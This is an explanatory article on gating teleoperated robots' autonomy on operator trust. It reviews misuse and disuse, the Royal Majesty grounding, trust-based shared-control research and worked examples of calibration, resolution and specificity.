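# How gating robot autonomy on operator trust amplifies miscalibrated trust

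## What does it mean to gate a robot's autonomy on its operator's trust?

Under trust-gated autonomy, how much a robot does by itself depends on how much its human operator trusts it. The controller (the software that turns commands and sensor readings into movement) leaves more of the work to the robot when the operator's trust rises and returns work to the operator when that trust falls. Engineers have proposed such rules for robots operated at a distance, notably in search and rescue. The rules are appealing because few people want a machine they distrust to take over. But an operator can trust a robot too much or too little, and the controller then sets the robot's autonomy according to that mistaken trust.

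### A search robot and its operator

In a hypothetical search after an earthquake, an operator outside a building controls a small ground robot inside it, using a joypad, a video feed and a map of the rooms. She can drive the robot by hand, click on a point on the map and let the robot find its own way there, or steer while the robot's software adjusts her steering. Such equipment is ordinary. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes a robot with the joypad and the clickable map, whose operator can switch between them mid-task.

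A robot can have many levels of autonomy between being driven by hand and operating on its own. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of remotely operated ground robots, distinguishes four levels. In direct teleoperation, the robot carries out the operator's commands directly. In safeguarded teleoperation, the robot blocks commands that would lead it into a hazard but does not propose a better route. In shared control, the robot helps control its own movement. In supervised autonomy, it does most of the navigating, and the operator steps in for exceptional cases. The survey treats these levels as points along a continuum, and real systems often mix them.

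A single number can stand for the position on that continuum. The autonomy level, *a*, is the share of control or of task steps that the robot has, from 0 (manual control) to 1 (full autonomy). Where robot and operator drive together, the number has an exact meaning. The software adds up the two velocity commands, each multiplied by a weight:

final command = (1 − *a*) × operator's command + *a* × robot's command

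If the operator commands 0.2 metres per second and the robot's planner outputs 0.6, the robot moves at 0.4 metres per second with an autonomy level of 0.5 and at 0.52 with a level of 0.8. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses a weighted average like this, with both weights fixed at one half. On other robots, the autonomy level is the share of the task's steps that the robot does. A robot that drives, maps and looks for victims, but leaves the operator to judge whether a victim is alive, does three steps out of four.

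Capability, *c*, is the robot's actual chance of succeeding at the task at hand, again from 0 to 1. It depends on both the robot and the task, so the search robot might have a capability of 0.9 in a clear corridor and only 0.4 on a staircase covered in rubble. Nobody can observe capability directly. The operator has an impression of it and an engineer may have an estimate from trials, but either may be wrong.

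### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

The standard definition of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's (2004) review of research on trust between people and trust in technology. *Trust in Automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The search operator is uncertain because she cannot see what lies behind the next door, and vulnerable because if the robot gets stuck there, she may lose both the robot and the time a victim had left. Her trust, *T*, runs from 0 to 1 here, as capability does, so that the two can be compared. Putting an attitude on the same scale as a probability is a convenience, but a controller that works with such numbers needs some such convention.

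Reliance is the behaviour of letting the robot act. In everyday speech people treat trust and reliance as the same thing, and some researchers have too. Lee and See separate them using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Suppose the operator has watched the robot cross two rooms without touching anything. She forms a belief about how well it avoids obstacles. That belief leads to her trust, which is an attitude, a feeling that the robot will manage the third room as well. She then forms the intention to let it try. Her reliance is only the last step, when she clicks on the map and takes her hands off the joypad.

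In Lee and See's phrase, trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", because other factors can intervene at each step between the two. Whether an operator intends to use the robot depends on her trust in it, but also on her workload, her sense of the risk, the effort of engaging the automation and her confidence in her own skill. Self-confidence matters a good deal. Lee and See report that operators with high self-confidence and low trust lean towards manual control, and that those with low self-confidence tend to use the automatic controller more. Even an operator who intends to use the robot may not have time to set it up. She can therefore trust the robot and still drive by hand, or distrust it and let it drive because she has three other screens to watch.

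Some designers of trust-based controllers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. This definition comes from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, and Lee and See found it to be the most widely used. The choice of definition matters in practice because a controller that infers trust from an operator's behavior may also be measuring her workload or self-confidence.

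### Misuse and disuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the usual names for the two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See add that disuse means rejecting capabilities the automation has, so declining to use a machine that does not work is not disuse.

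Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the cruise industry, the ship's GPS antenna cable separated about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from course and speed, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. An alarm sounded for one second in a room behind the bridge, and the main display did not visibly change. The officers kept following the display. One of them mistook a buoy on the radar for the one he expected, and later explained that the display had made it seem unnecessary to check. Another took no action when lookouts reported lights and shallow water that should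 not have been there. By then the ship was about 17 miles from where the officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Lee and See give the time off course as 24 hours, but the times in the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* point to about 33 and a half. The ship was due to leave at noon on 9 June, the cable came apart about 52 minutes after departure, and the ship ran aground at about 22:25 the next evening. The investigators listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in their statement of probable cause, and also listed poor training, a badly designed bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. Trust was therefore one cause among several, but the accident is still a clear case of people relying on a machine long after it had lost its capability.

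Lee and See's example of disuse comes from a study of paper mills by the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff, in which some operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. *I wouldn't bank on IT*, a commentator's review of Zuboff's book, describes a "crisis of trust" among the pulp mill workers, who did not know what the symbols on their new screens really meant or what pressing a button accomplished. A possible case in robotics comes from the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after the 2011 tsunami. Workers there drove the inspection robots entirely by hand although the robots had various autonomous capabilities, and Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a lack of trust. Whether it was disuse in the strict sense depends on how well those capabilities would have worked inside a wrecked reactor building.

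The definitions of misuse and disuse need to be extended slightly to fit a trust gate. Parasuraman and Riley had in mind operators who choose when to switch automation on and off. With a trust gate, the controller does the switching, and the operator may not have decided anything. Misuse then means that the operator and controller together let the robot do a task it is unfit for, and disuse means that they keep it from doing a task it would do well. Whether the robot is unfit depends partly on the alternative. A robot that succeeds six times in ten may be the better choice if the operator, steering over a delayed video link, succeeds only four times in ten.

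### Who or what sets the autonomy level?

There are three basic arrangements for deciding how much the search robot does by itself, though actual systems combine them.

In operator-chosen autonomy, the operator switches between autonomy levels as she sees fit. Chiou and colleagues call this human-initiative control. In their earlier experiments, operators switched in response to the situation and to declining performance, and they tended to return to a preferred mode. Trust in the software was one factor that could shape that preference. *Hector UI* (2025) presents an interface for rescue and inspection robots that offers a similar choice. The operator can watch the robot carry out a mission autonomously and pause or stop it at any time. In operator-chosen autonomy, trust affects the autonomy level only through the operator's judgement, which also draws on everything else she knows.

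In capability-gated autonomy, the controller sets the level of autonomy from evidence about how well the robot can do, or is doing, the task. Few systems measure capability directly, but several come close. The switching software of Chiou and colleagues continuously monitors task performance and can change the level when performance drops, though the operator can change it too. The robot team in *MOSAIC* (2026) works autonomously whenever possible and moves to lower levels when it needs human help. Its level depends on the mission, the robot's state and the complexity of the task, but not on the operator's trust.

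In trust-gated autonomy, the controller sets the robot's level of autonomy from the operator's trust, which the operator may report or the controller may infer from the operator's behaviour. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) called for computational models of trust that could inform switching between levels, and this work has continued. Some controllers use trust for a different purpose. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) sets out a plan to estimate a supervisor's trust on board and adjust the autonomous system to guide that trust towards an appropriate level, whereas a gate uses trust to set the level of autonomy.

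The arrangements respond differently when the search robot leaves the clear corridor for the rubble-covered staircase and its capability falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Suppose the operator was impressed by how the robot handled the corridor and keeps her trust at 0.8. A capability gate with a good estimate of *c* lowers the autonomy level at the foot of the stairs, while a trust gate leaves it unchanged. If the operator sets the level herself, she may also leave the robot in charge, or she may take the joypad because stairs make her nervous or because she has a hand free.

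### The two simplest gates

The simplest trust gate makes autonomy proportional to trust. When both run from 0 to 1, autonomy can simply equal trust (*a* = *T*). Li and Zhang (2023) state the proportional rule explicitly in *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*. They argue that people tend to accept more autonomy from robots they trust more, and that a robot whose autonomy matches the operator's trust will spare her unpleasant surprises. They define the autonomy level as the probability that the robot follows its own reasoning when an instruction contradicts it. If the operator sends the search robot to a victim just as it detects a gas leak in another building, a robot at level 0.9 goes to the leak instead of obeying her nine times in ten, and a robot at level 0.1 does so once in ten.

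Li and Zhang do not think the rule is enough, because at low trust it may lead to disuse or micromanagement and waste what the robot could contribute. They therefore apply the proportional rule only when the relationship between operator and robot is stable. At the start of a mission, or after something has damaged trust, they have the robot work to build or repair trust, for instance by explaining its decisions.

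The other simple gate is a threshold, where the robot acts autonomously if trust reaches a set level and otherwise leaves control to the operator. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose something close to this for search missions. Before the mission, the team would agree on the conditions under which autonomy changes, possibly with numerical thresholds that trigger the change automatically. Low trust together with high moral stakes, as with an unreliable drone near civilians, would require a lower level of autonomy. High trust with low stakes, as with a slow rover mapping an empty building, might permit full autonomy. This scheme differs from a pure threshold gate because it also takes the stakes into account. Webb and Hunt also recognise that people can trust robots too much, and suggest countering this with timely warnings about a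 robot's limits.

With a threshold of 0.7, the two gates turn the same levels of trust into the following levels of autonomy.

| Operator's trust (*T*) | Proportional gate | Threshold gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Neither rule includes the robot's capability, which can affect the autonomy level only through the operator's trust. A great deal therefore depends on how closely trust follows capability from task to task and moment to moment.

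### The argument against trust gates

The argument has five steps. The first four would show that a trust gate lets errors in the operator's trust affect the robot's behaviour. The claim that the gate makes those errors larger depends on the fifth.

1. How much autonomy suits a task depends on the robot's capability at that task, on how well the operator would do it by hand and on the cost of failure. It does not depend on how the operator feels about the robot.
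2. A trust gate sets the autonomy level from the operator's trust. The level therefore changes when trust changes, even if capability has stayed the same, and stays the same when capability changes without a change in trust.
3. Operators' trust is often wrong. It may lie above the robot's capability (overtrust) or below it (distrust), and it may take time to catch up when capability changes.
4. Under overtrust the gate leaves the robot tasks at which it is likely to fail, which is misuse. Under distrust it withholds tasks that the robot would do well, which is disuse.
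5. An operator who sets the level herself acts on more than trust, and her workload, her self-confidence or a sense of danger may keep a mistaken attitude from becoming a mistaken act. A trust gate removes these checks. The level it sets also governs how much she sees of the robot working by itself, and hence what she can learn about its capability. An error of trust thus has a larger or longer-lasting effect with the gate than without it.

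## How do trust-based controllers work, and how have they performed?

Designers who tie autonomy to trust usually start from what operators will accept, as Li and Zhang do in their case for the proportional rule. They also connect acceptance with performance, because an operator who is uneasy about a robot's decisions may keep interrupting it, which makes the robot slow and dependent, especially when commands arrive late. In the search after the earthquake, a robot that turns away from its assigned building may have a good reason, but an operator who distrusts it will probably order it back.

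The cognitive scientists Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi made a more general case, for any agent to which someone delegates a task. In their theory, trust is the state of mind behind delegation and consists largely of beliefs about whether the agent is able and willing to do the task. People therefore have reason to give more discretion to agents they trust and to keep closer control of those they trust less, which is sensible as long as their beliefs are roughly true.

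Operators may also come to accept a robot's autonomy after experiencing it. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024), people guided a remote robot along a set path, with more or less help from the robot. They trusted it more when it had more autonomy, even though they had less control. They also followed the path more accurately, so better results may explain the higher trust. Either way, an operator's low trust is weak evidence that she would object to a more autonomous robot once she had seen it work.

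Yue Wang, an engineer at Clemson University, gives a quite different reason in *Trust-Based Control and Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems*. Improper trust leads operators to give a robot too much or too little autonomy, which lowers performance and adds to their workload. This resembles the complaint against trust gates. Wang proposes that a controller help decide how much autonomy to give the robot, using a measure of trust that it calculates objectively.

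A controller can get a value for trust in two ways. It can estimate the trust the operator feels, either by asking her or by inferring it from what she does. Or it can calculate a value from records of how well the robot and operator have performed, which may be higher or lower than the trust she feels.

### Trust calculated from performance

Saeidi and Wang (2015), in *Trust and self-confidence based autonomy allocation for robotic systems*, describe a controller that switches between a manual and an autonomous mode. It calculates one number for trust in the robot and another for the operator's self-confidence, using what they call "objective and unbiased measures" of the human-robot system. It then compares the two, imitating a comparison that Lee and See report operators make themselves. In a simple version, the robot drives while trust is 0.8 and self-confidence is 0.5, and the operator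 gets the controls back if trust drops to 0.4.

Wang classes the trust part of this scheme as a time-series model, in which each new value of trust depends partly on earlier values. A minimal model of that type, with made-up weights, would be:

new trust = 0.8 × old trust + 0.2 × latest performance

Saeidi and Wang's experiments indicated that their scheme can capture how people allocate autonomy. They thought people don't always allocate it well, so they added an algorithm that helps the operator shift gradually towards a better pattern. The algorithm uses model predictive control, which predicts the results of possible actions over a short period, takes the first step of the best plan and then recalculates. Saeidi and Wang showed in simulations that the correction works.

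In 2017, Saeidi and Wang, now with John Wagner, replaced the switch with a blend of the manual and autonomous commands. The controller multiplies each command by a factor that depends on computed trust, so trust in effect sets the *a* of the weighted average described earlier. The operator steers with a haptic joystick, which pushes back against her hand. The controller scales that force by a second trust value, the robot's trust in the operator, to reduce her physical effort.

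Changing these two factors while the robot is moving can make the system unstable, according to Wang, even when the operator's trust is well placed. Delayed signals increase the risk. Engineers address this by making each part of the system passive, meaning it never puts out more energy than it has taken in, because a chain of passive parts stays stable. In tests with human operators, the Clemson controllers generally improved the robot's performance and reduced workload compared with manual allocation, and participants generally preferred them.

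In a related design, more trust can reduce a robot's autonomy. The robots in *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) normally plan their own routes between the centres of squares on a grid, which is safe but indirect. If the operator trusts a robot to pass between two obstacles and is not overloaded, the system switches to manual planning, and the operator marks out a shorter route between them. This route is riskier, so overtrust could still lead to a collision.

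*Reconciling Conflicting Intents* (2024), by engineers at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an and the University of Liverpool, presents another blended controller. It combines several trust factors into two running estimates, one of the human's trust in the robot and one of the robot's trust in the human. It updates them with a Kalman filter, a standard method that weighs a prediction against a new, noisy measurement according to how uncertain each one is. The controller then plans a short way ahead, much as in model predictive control, and changes the weights in that calculation as trust changes, which continuously raises or lowers the degree of automation.

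Twenty people tried the controller in a navigation task. Compared with a controller that switched control back and forth, it reduced their workload by 14.3% and raised usability by 9.9%. Those gains are useful, but abrupt switching is unpleasant whatever triggers it, so a gradual blend that ignored trust might have done as well.

The argument against trust gates is much weaker when the controller computes trust only from performance. The argument's second step is that autonomy changes with the operator's trust, but here it changes with computed trust, which is effectively an estimate of capability. Suppose the search robot has crossed ten rooms without errors, but the operator distrusts it because a different robot failed her last year. A gate on her felt trust would keep her driving by hand, whereas a gate on computed trust would give the robot more of the work, as a capability gate would.

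Computed trust can still be wrong, because past performance is only a proxy for capability at the next task. The search robot arrives at the rubble-covered staircase with a high trust score from the corridor. If its performance then drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the minimal model above lowers trust to 0.80, then 0.72, then 0.66, so a threshold of 0.7 returns control only at the third update. Designers also fit some of these models to people, and the more closely computed trust matches what people feel, the more of their mistakes it will include. Saeidi and Wang wanted to reproduce operators' own pattern of allocation, and one of the Clemson models that Wang describes uses direct reports of trust as well as performance and faults.

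A controller that ignores the operator's feelings may give a nervous operator a very independent robot, so it can't guarantee a level of autonomy she accepts. A designer can't claim the full benefits of both acceptance and objectivity for the same trust value, because acceptance is a reason to gate autonomy on the trust an operator feels, while objectivity is a reason to gate it on computed trust.

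Some recent controllers drop the word trust and estimate capability openly. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) sets the robot's share of a blended command from two confidence scores. One is for the software's reading of what the operator wants, and the other is for the robot's ability to do it:

robot's share = σ[κ × (intent confidence × capability confidence − τ) − disagreement]

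Here σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, τ sets the midpoint, κ sets how sharply the share changes around it, and disagreement measures how far apart the two commands' directions are. With a τ of 0.5, a κ of 10 and no disagreement (settings chosen for illustration), two confidences of 0.9 give the robot a share of 0.96. If capability confidence falls to 0.4, the share falls to 0.20. The share is only as reliable as the robot's confidence estimates, but the operator's opinion of the robot does not affect it.

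### Trust inferred from the operator

The most detailed attempt to track felt trust comes from Xu's (2016) doctoral thesis at McGill University, *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*. The robots follow a visible boundary, such as a coastline or the edge of a road, while a supervisor watches and takes over the steering when she wants to. Xu and Gregory Dudek developed OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which estimates the supervisor's trust every few seconds as a probability distribution from 0 to 1.

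OPTIMo begins by predicting how the robot's recent work will have changed her trust:

expected trust = previous trust + personal bias + *w*₁ × failure rate + *w*₂ × change in failure rate

The failure rate is the share of camera frames in which the robot could not produce a steering command. For a supervisor with no bias, a *w*₁ of −0.10 and a *w*₂ of −0.05, a rise in the failure rate from 0 to 0.4 lowers trust from 0.70 to an expected 0.64.

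The model then compares this prediction with what the operator does. If she takes over, it raises the probability that her trust is low or falling. She can also press buttons to report that her trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and between sessions she rates it on a scale. Taking over does not always mean distrust, since some people like to micromanage and others step in because the robot has a new target. OPTIMo allows for both of these reasons, which partly addresses the difficulty of inferring trust from reliance.

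Xu fitted a separate model to each of 21 people using their first five sessions, then used it to predict their trust reports in the next five. When the model updated every three seconds, its typical error was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicted and reported trust correlated significantly for only a third of the participants, though five reports per person are too few to give strong evidence. These figures measure how well the model predicts the trust people report, not whether that trust is warranted. If a supervisor trusted the robot too much, a perfect estimate of felt trust would reproduce that overtrust.

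A companion program, TACtiC (Trust-Aware Conservative Control), slows the robot and smooths its steering when the supervisor's trust drops. It compares the latest trust estimate with the highest or lowest value of the previous 15 seconds, and steps in if the drop passes a threshold set from that supervisor's past behaviour. The changes last until trust has recovered by a set amount. In the milder version, the robot travels at 80% of its normal speed. If it issues ten commands a second, each steering command is then about 82% the previous command and 18% the new one. Xu intended the robot's hesitancy to prompt the supervisor to help.

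TACtiC therefore gates the robot's speed and boldness more than its share of control, which stays the same unless the supervisor takes over. It also reacts only to losses of trust. If the robot can't find any boundary, the failure rate rises and estimated trust may fall, even if the supervisor has noticed nothing. But if the robot smoothly follows the wrong coastline while the supervisor watches without concern, neither signal changes and the robot continues at full speed.

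In Xu's main test, 46 people supervised simulated drones with a mildly cautious version of TACtiC, with a strongly cautious version and without TACtiC. All three setups could learn from the supervisor's corrections. The mildly cautious version ranked first on average, both on task results (coverage and interventions) and on participants' opinions (perceived collaboration and trust). The evidence was strong for the opinions (p = 0.003) and weak for the task results (p = 0.061). The size of the difference was not significant on any single measure.

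On average, the strongly cautious drones covered more of the boundary and needed fewer interventions than the drones without TACtiC, yet participants trusted them least, and many found them frustratingly slow. The differences were small, but they show how trust can diverge from performance. A controller that adjusted itself to please these supervisors might have given up a setting that was working.

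Twelve of the participants then rode in a self-driving research vehicle on a one-kilometre gravel circuit at the Canadian Space Agency. The cautious version again ranked higher, but none of the differences were significant. Most riders were wary, and only four were comfortable enough to reach the top speed of 20 kilometres per hour. One rider, who had been busy pressing the trust buttons, remarked that "it dawned on me pretty late that I was not actually in control". Xu reports the comment as praise, and the rider did mention feeling comfortable, but it could just as well describe someone who had stopped paying attention.

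This line of work explicitly aims to increase trust as well as respond to it. The abstract of *Towards Efficient Collaborations with Trust-Seeking Adaptive Robots* describes "maximally trusting and efficient" human-robot teams as a goal. In his thesis, Xu also considers persuading supervisors to stop intervening when the robot is doing well. That would be a good way to treat disuse, but increasing trust is the wrong goal for a supervisor who already trusts the robot too much.

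### A search-and-rescue test of matching autonomy to trust

Li and Zhang tested the proportional rule, or something close to it. Sixteen students played a simulated search-and-rescue game with two robots. They had to find victims in damaged buildings, some blocked by fire, before a gas leak in one building caused an explosion. The robots could put out fires and carry the injured, but only the human could treat injuries. Either the human or a robot could shut off the gas, but only the robots could detect it.

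Each student practised with one robot at an autonomy level of 0.9 and another at 0.1, then rated their trust in each on a ten-point scale. In the baseline condition of the main test, each robot kept a fixed level of autonomy based on this rating. In the other condition, the robots inferred trust during play, adjusted their autonomy to it and tried to build or repair it where necessary. All the students played under both conditions, in varying order, over six trials.

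The robots inferred trust from messages alone, because a remote operator may be too far away for a camera or a skin sensor to be of any use. The human could ask a robot what it was doing or send it to a building, and the robot could agree, refuse, explain its choice or pass on information. Li and Zhang model how often each kind of message occurs:

message rate = base rate × exp(weighted sum of features)

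The features include how often the sender has already messaged the recipient and vice versa, whether the sender is human, and how much the human trusts the robot. Each student's weights come from the practice rounds. For example, if trust has a weight of −2 for status questions, an operator whose trust is 0.8 asks them about 30% as often as one whose trust is 0.2, other things being equal.

During the game, the controller reverses this calculation and infers trust from the operator's messages. Suppose trust levels of 0.2 and 0.8 seem equally likely, and the operator asks nothing for a while. If the chance of this silence is 0.3 at the lower level and 0.6 at the higher, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher level from one half to two thirds. Expected trust rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and autonomy rises with it under the proportional rule. However, she may have been silent because she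 was busy treating a victim, rather than because she trusted the robot.

For dangerous settings, Li and Zhang suggest replacing the expected value with a more pessimistic estimate based on the same probabilities. This protects against uncertainty about how much the operator trusts the robot, but does little when the operator clearly trusts it too much.

With adaptive robots, teams finished without an explosion in almost 100% of trials, significantly more often than with fixed autonomy (p < .001), and the students sent fewer commands (p < .05). Successful runs took about the same time in both conditions. The students also rated the adaptive robots higher for ease, helpfulness, trust, being part of the team, and how much their responses improved trust. All 16 said they would choose the adaptive robots for future work, though two wanted a way to override them.

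Li and Zhang attribute the result to people's low initial trust. With fixed autonomy, that low trust kept the robots following orders, even when they had information about the gas that the human lacked. Li and Zhang had warned of this disuse when they called the matching rule intuitive, and it is the best experimental support here for half of the case against trust gates. An operator's early distrust fed directly into the controller and persisted there, and more explosions followed.

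It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from any one change, because the adaptive robots inferred trust instead of using a rating, updated their autonomy as they went, and explained themselves to the operator. An explanation about a gas leak might save lives at any level of autonomy, because it tells the operator where the gas is. The adaptive robots also still matched autonomy to trust whenever the relationship was stable. The study therefore compares a fixed trust gate with one that updates and is accompanied by explanations. It has no condition in which the operator, or the robots' evidence about the task, set the level of autonomy.

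The study also doesn't test overtrust. The robots in this game had information that the human lacked, so letting them decide was usually wise, and raising low trust brought it closer to the level that was warranted. Li and Zhang describe no trials with a faulty robot. If a robot had misread its gas sensor, the same reassuring messages could have raised the human's trust, and with it the robot's autonomy, while the robot was wrong.

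Li and Zhang's list of trust repair methods includes apologies, information about the robot's confidence, and denial, in which the robot admits an error but says it was not at fault. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found denial the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust after a failure. Denial does not make the robot any better at the task, so it may preserve trust that should have fallen.

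### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The delivery study is also an example of recent work that estimates felt trust but does not yet use the estimates to control a robot in real time. It used a statistical model to estimate trust from what people did, and found that they were more likely to send a robot out autonomously when their trust was high. The estimates agreed well enough with people's own ratings to be interpretable. Similarly, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* fitted models of trust to data from 51 people and left the controller that would use them to future work.

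Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, reviewed 101 studies from 2013 to 2023 that built a trust model for robots and tested it experimentally. They write that models of human trust have seldom influenced what a robot does during an interaction, although researchers have recently begun to change this.

Other recent tests measure trust as an outcome. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive alongside a simulated autonomous car as it merged, then rated how much they had trusted it to behave safely. The researchers used these ratings to compare three controllers. Such a test can show which driving style people trust, but not what happens when the car adjusts its driving to their trust.

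Several new controllers adjust autonomy to something about the operator other than trust. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models how likely the operator is to override the robot and works out when a human intervention is worthwhile. In a task where a quadrotor drone had to hold its altitude, the switching rule did better than leaving either the human or the machine in charge throughout. Readiness to override is related to trust, but it is a prediction about behaviour, and the rule weighs it against task cost instead of letting it alone set the robot's autonomy.

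*Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that shares control of a robot arm according to how certain it is about what the operator wants. The paper lists trust between human and robot among the signals that others have used. The system tracks the operator's gaze and joystick movements to estimate the probability that she is reaching for each of six objects. When all six are equally likely, she has full control. When one has a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.02 each, the controller puts a weight of about 0.27 on following her commands and 0.73 on moving toward the likely object.

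In a test with 20 participants, this method cut the time to retrieve an object by at least 61% compared with two existing methods, and reduced the operator's input by at least 60%. The method avoids errors of trust, but it doesn't establish whether the robot can do what the operator wants, so a robot may identify the intended object with high confidence and still drop it.

None of these tests deliberately induced the wrong level of trust and then used it to gate a robot's autonomy. Li and Zhang's baseline comes closest, but its low trust arose by itself, and nobody used the same robots while choosing the autonomy level themselves. A simple experiment could have one group watch a robot succeed at easy tasks and another watch the same robot fail at hard ones, before both groups used it for a task of medium difficulty. Each group would work once with a trust gate, once with a capability gate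 and once with the operator choosing the level.

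## In what ways can trust fail to match a robot's capability?

An operator's trust in a robot may match its capability on some tasks but not others, or match it on average but be wrong every time. Lee and See distinguish these cases by three properties of trust, which they call calibration, resolution and specificity.

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace the idea of calibration to work from the 1980s and 1990s. Bauhs and Cooke (1994) used "calibration" for the relation between people's reliance on a system and the system's reliability. In their study, information about the system made people's confidence in it more accurate but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. Lee and Moray (1994) instead compared trust with the system's capability, and Lee and See later did the same. Mehrotra and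 colleagues found that researchers still do not agree on a definition of appropriate trust.

To measure each defect, the examples below use the robot's capability as the correct autonomy level (*a* = *c*). This is a simplification, since the best level also depends on the operator's skill and the consequences of failure.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely trust matches capability. Lee and See show it on a plot with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, points above it are overtrust, and points below it are distrust. If the search robot has a 0.6 chance of crossing a room and the operator's trust is 0.8, her trust is 0.2 above the diagonal.

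With a proportional gate, autonomy equals trust (*a* = *T*), so the vertical axis of the same plot also shows autonomy. A point 0.2 above the diagonal represents a robot with 0.2 too much autonomy. If the operator's error were the same in every task, a designer who knew its size could subtract it.

Calibration is hard to measure because trust, an attitude, and a robot's success rate have no common unit. To address this, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had people watch videos of a robot picking up and placing an object, then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Someone who bets on the robot presumably thinks it has a better than even chance of succeeding.

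Trust ratings can be low even when a system works perfectly. In *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) had 82 students adjust the lights in a simulated smart home, by hand or through an automatic controller for each room. All four controllers made no errors in the first 12 trials, but average trust in each was only 44 to 47 out of 100. These ratings are hard to interpret because the students were very confident they could do the job themselves and used the controllers in only about a third of trials, so they may have had little reason to form an opinion. A gate that assigned work in proportion to the ratings would still have given each controller less than half the work.

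### Resolution

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes different levels of capability. It is poor when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. Suppose the search robot's capability runs from 0.40 on its hardest task to 0.95 on its easiest, while the operator's trust runs only from 0.65 to 0.75. She ranks the tasks correctly but trusts the robot almost equally on all of them.

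A proportional gate then barely changes the robot's autonomy. The robot gets an autonomy level of 0.65 on the hardest task, which is 0.25 too high, and 0.75 on the easiest, which is 0.20 too low. The level is about right only when the robot's capability is near 0.70.

An engineer might try to restore the range by increasing the gate's gain, meaning how much autonomy changes for a given change in trust. Stretching a range of 0.10 to cover 0.55 takes a gain of 5.5:

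*a* = 0.40 + 5.5 × (*T* − 0.65)

This would work if the controller knew her trust exactly, but the gain also multiplies errors in the trust estimate. An error of 0.05 in estimated trust becomes an error of about 0.28 in autonomy. The typical error of Xu's trust model, 0.16, would become an autonomy error of 0.88, which is more than the range the gate was meant to restore.

Averaging many estimates would reduce the noise but take longer. Reducing it from 0.88 to 0.10 takes about 77 independent estimates, or nearly four minutes at Xu's rate of one every three seconds. Successive estimates of the same person tend to share their errors, so the real wait would be longer, and the robot may have already climbed the stairs or fallen by then.

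Resolution can also vary across the range of capability. Lee and See report some evidence that trust declines quite rapidly once reliability drops below a certain level, which different studies put at 90%, 70% and 60%. If an operator's trust falls this way, a proportional gate behaves rather like a threshold gate, with the threshold at the point where her trust collapses. Other people's trust changes relatively little as capability changes, so the same gate would suit some operators much better than others.

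### Functional and temporal specificity

Functional specificity is the degree to which a person distinguishes between a machine's functions and modes when deciding how much to trust it. When it is low, the person's trust reflects the system as a whole. Suppose 60% of the search robot's tasks are on flat floor, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and the other 40% are on stairs, where it succeeds 40% of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.73. An operator whose trust in "the robot" is 0.73 is exactly right about its overall success rate.

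| Task | Share of tasks | Capability | Autonomy from a proportional gate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 60% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.22 too little |
| Stairs | 40% | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.33 too much |

The errors cancel out over the mission, so average autonomy is also exactly right. But the robot has the wrong level of autonomy on every task, and the average size of the error is 0.26.

With the same trust, a threshold gate set at 0.7 gives the robot full autonomy everywhere, including on stairs. If the operator could succeed at 70% of either kind of task by hand, the team would succeed at 73 tasks in 100 under this gate, compared with 85 if the robot took the flat floors and she took the stairs. Suppose the next building has more stairs, so that only half the tasks are on flat floors. The robot's average success rate falls to 0.675. If the operator's trust falls with it, the gate returns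 every task to her, including those on flat floors, even though the robot performs as well there as before.

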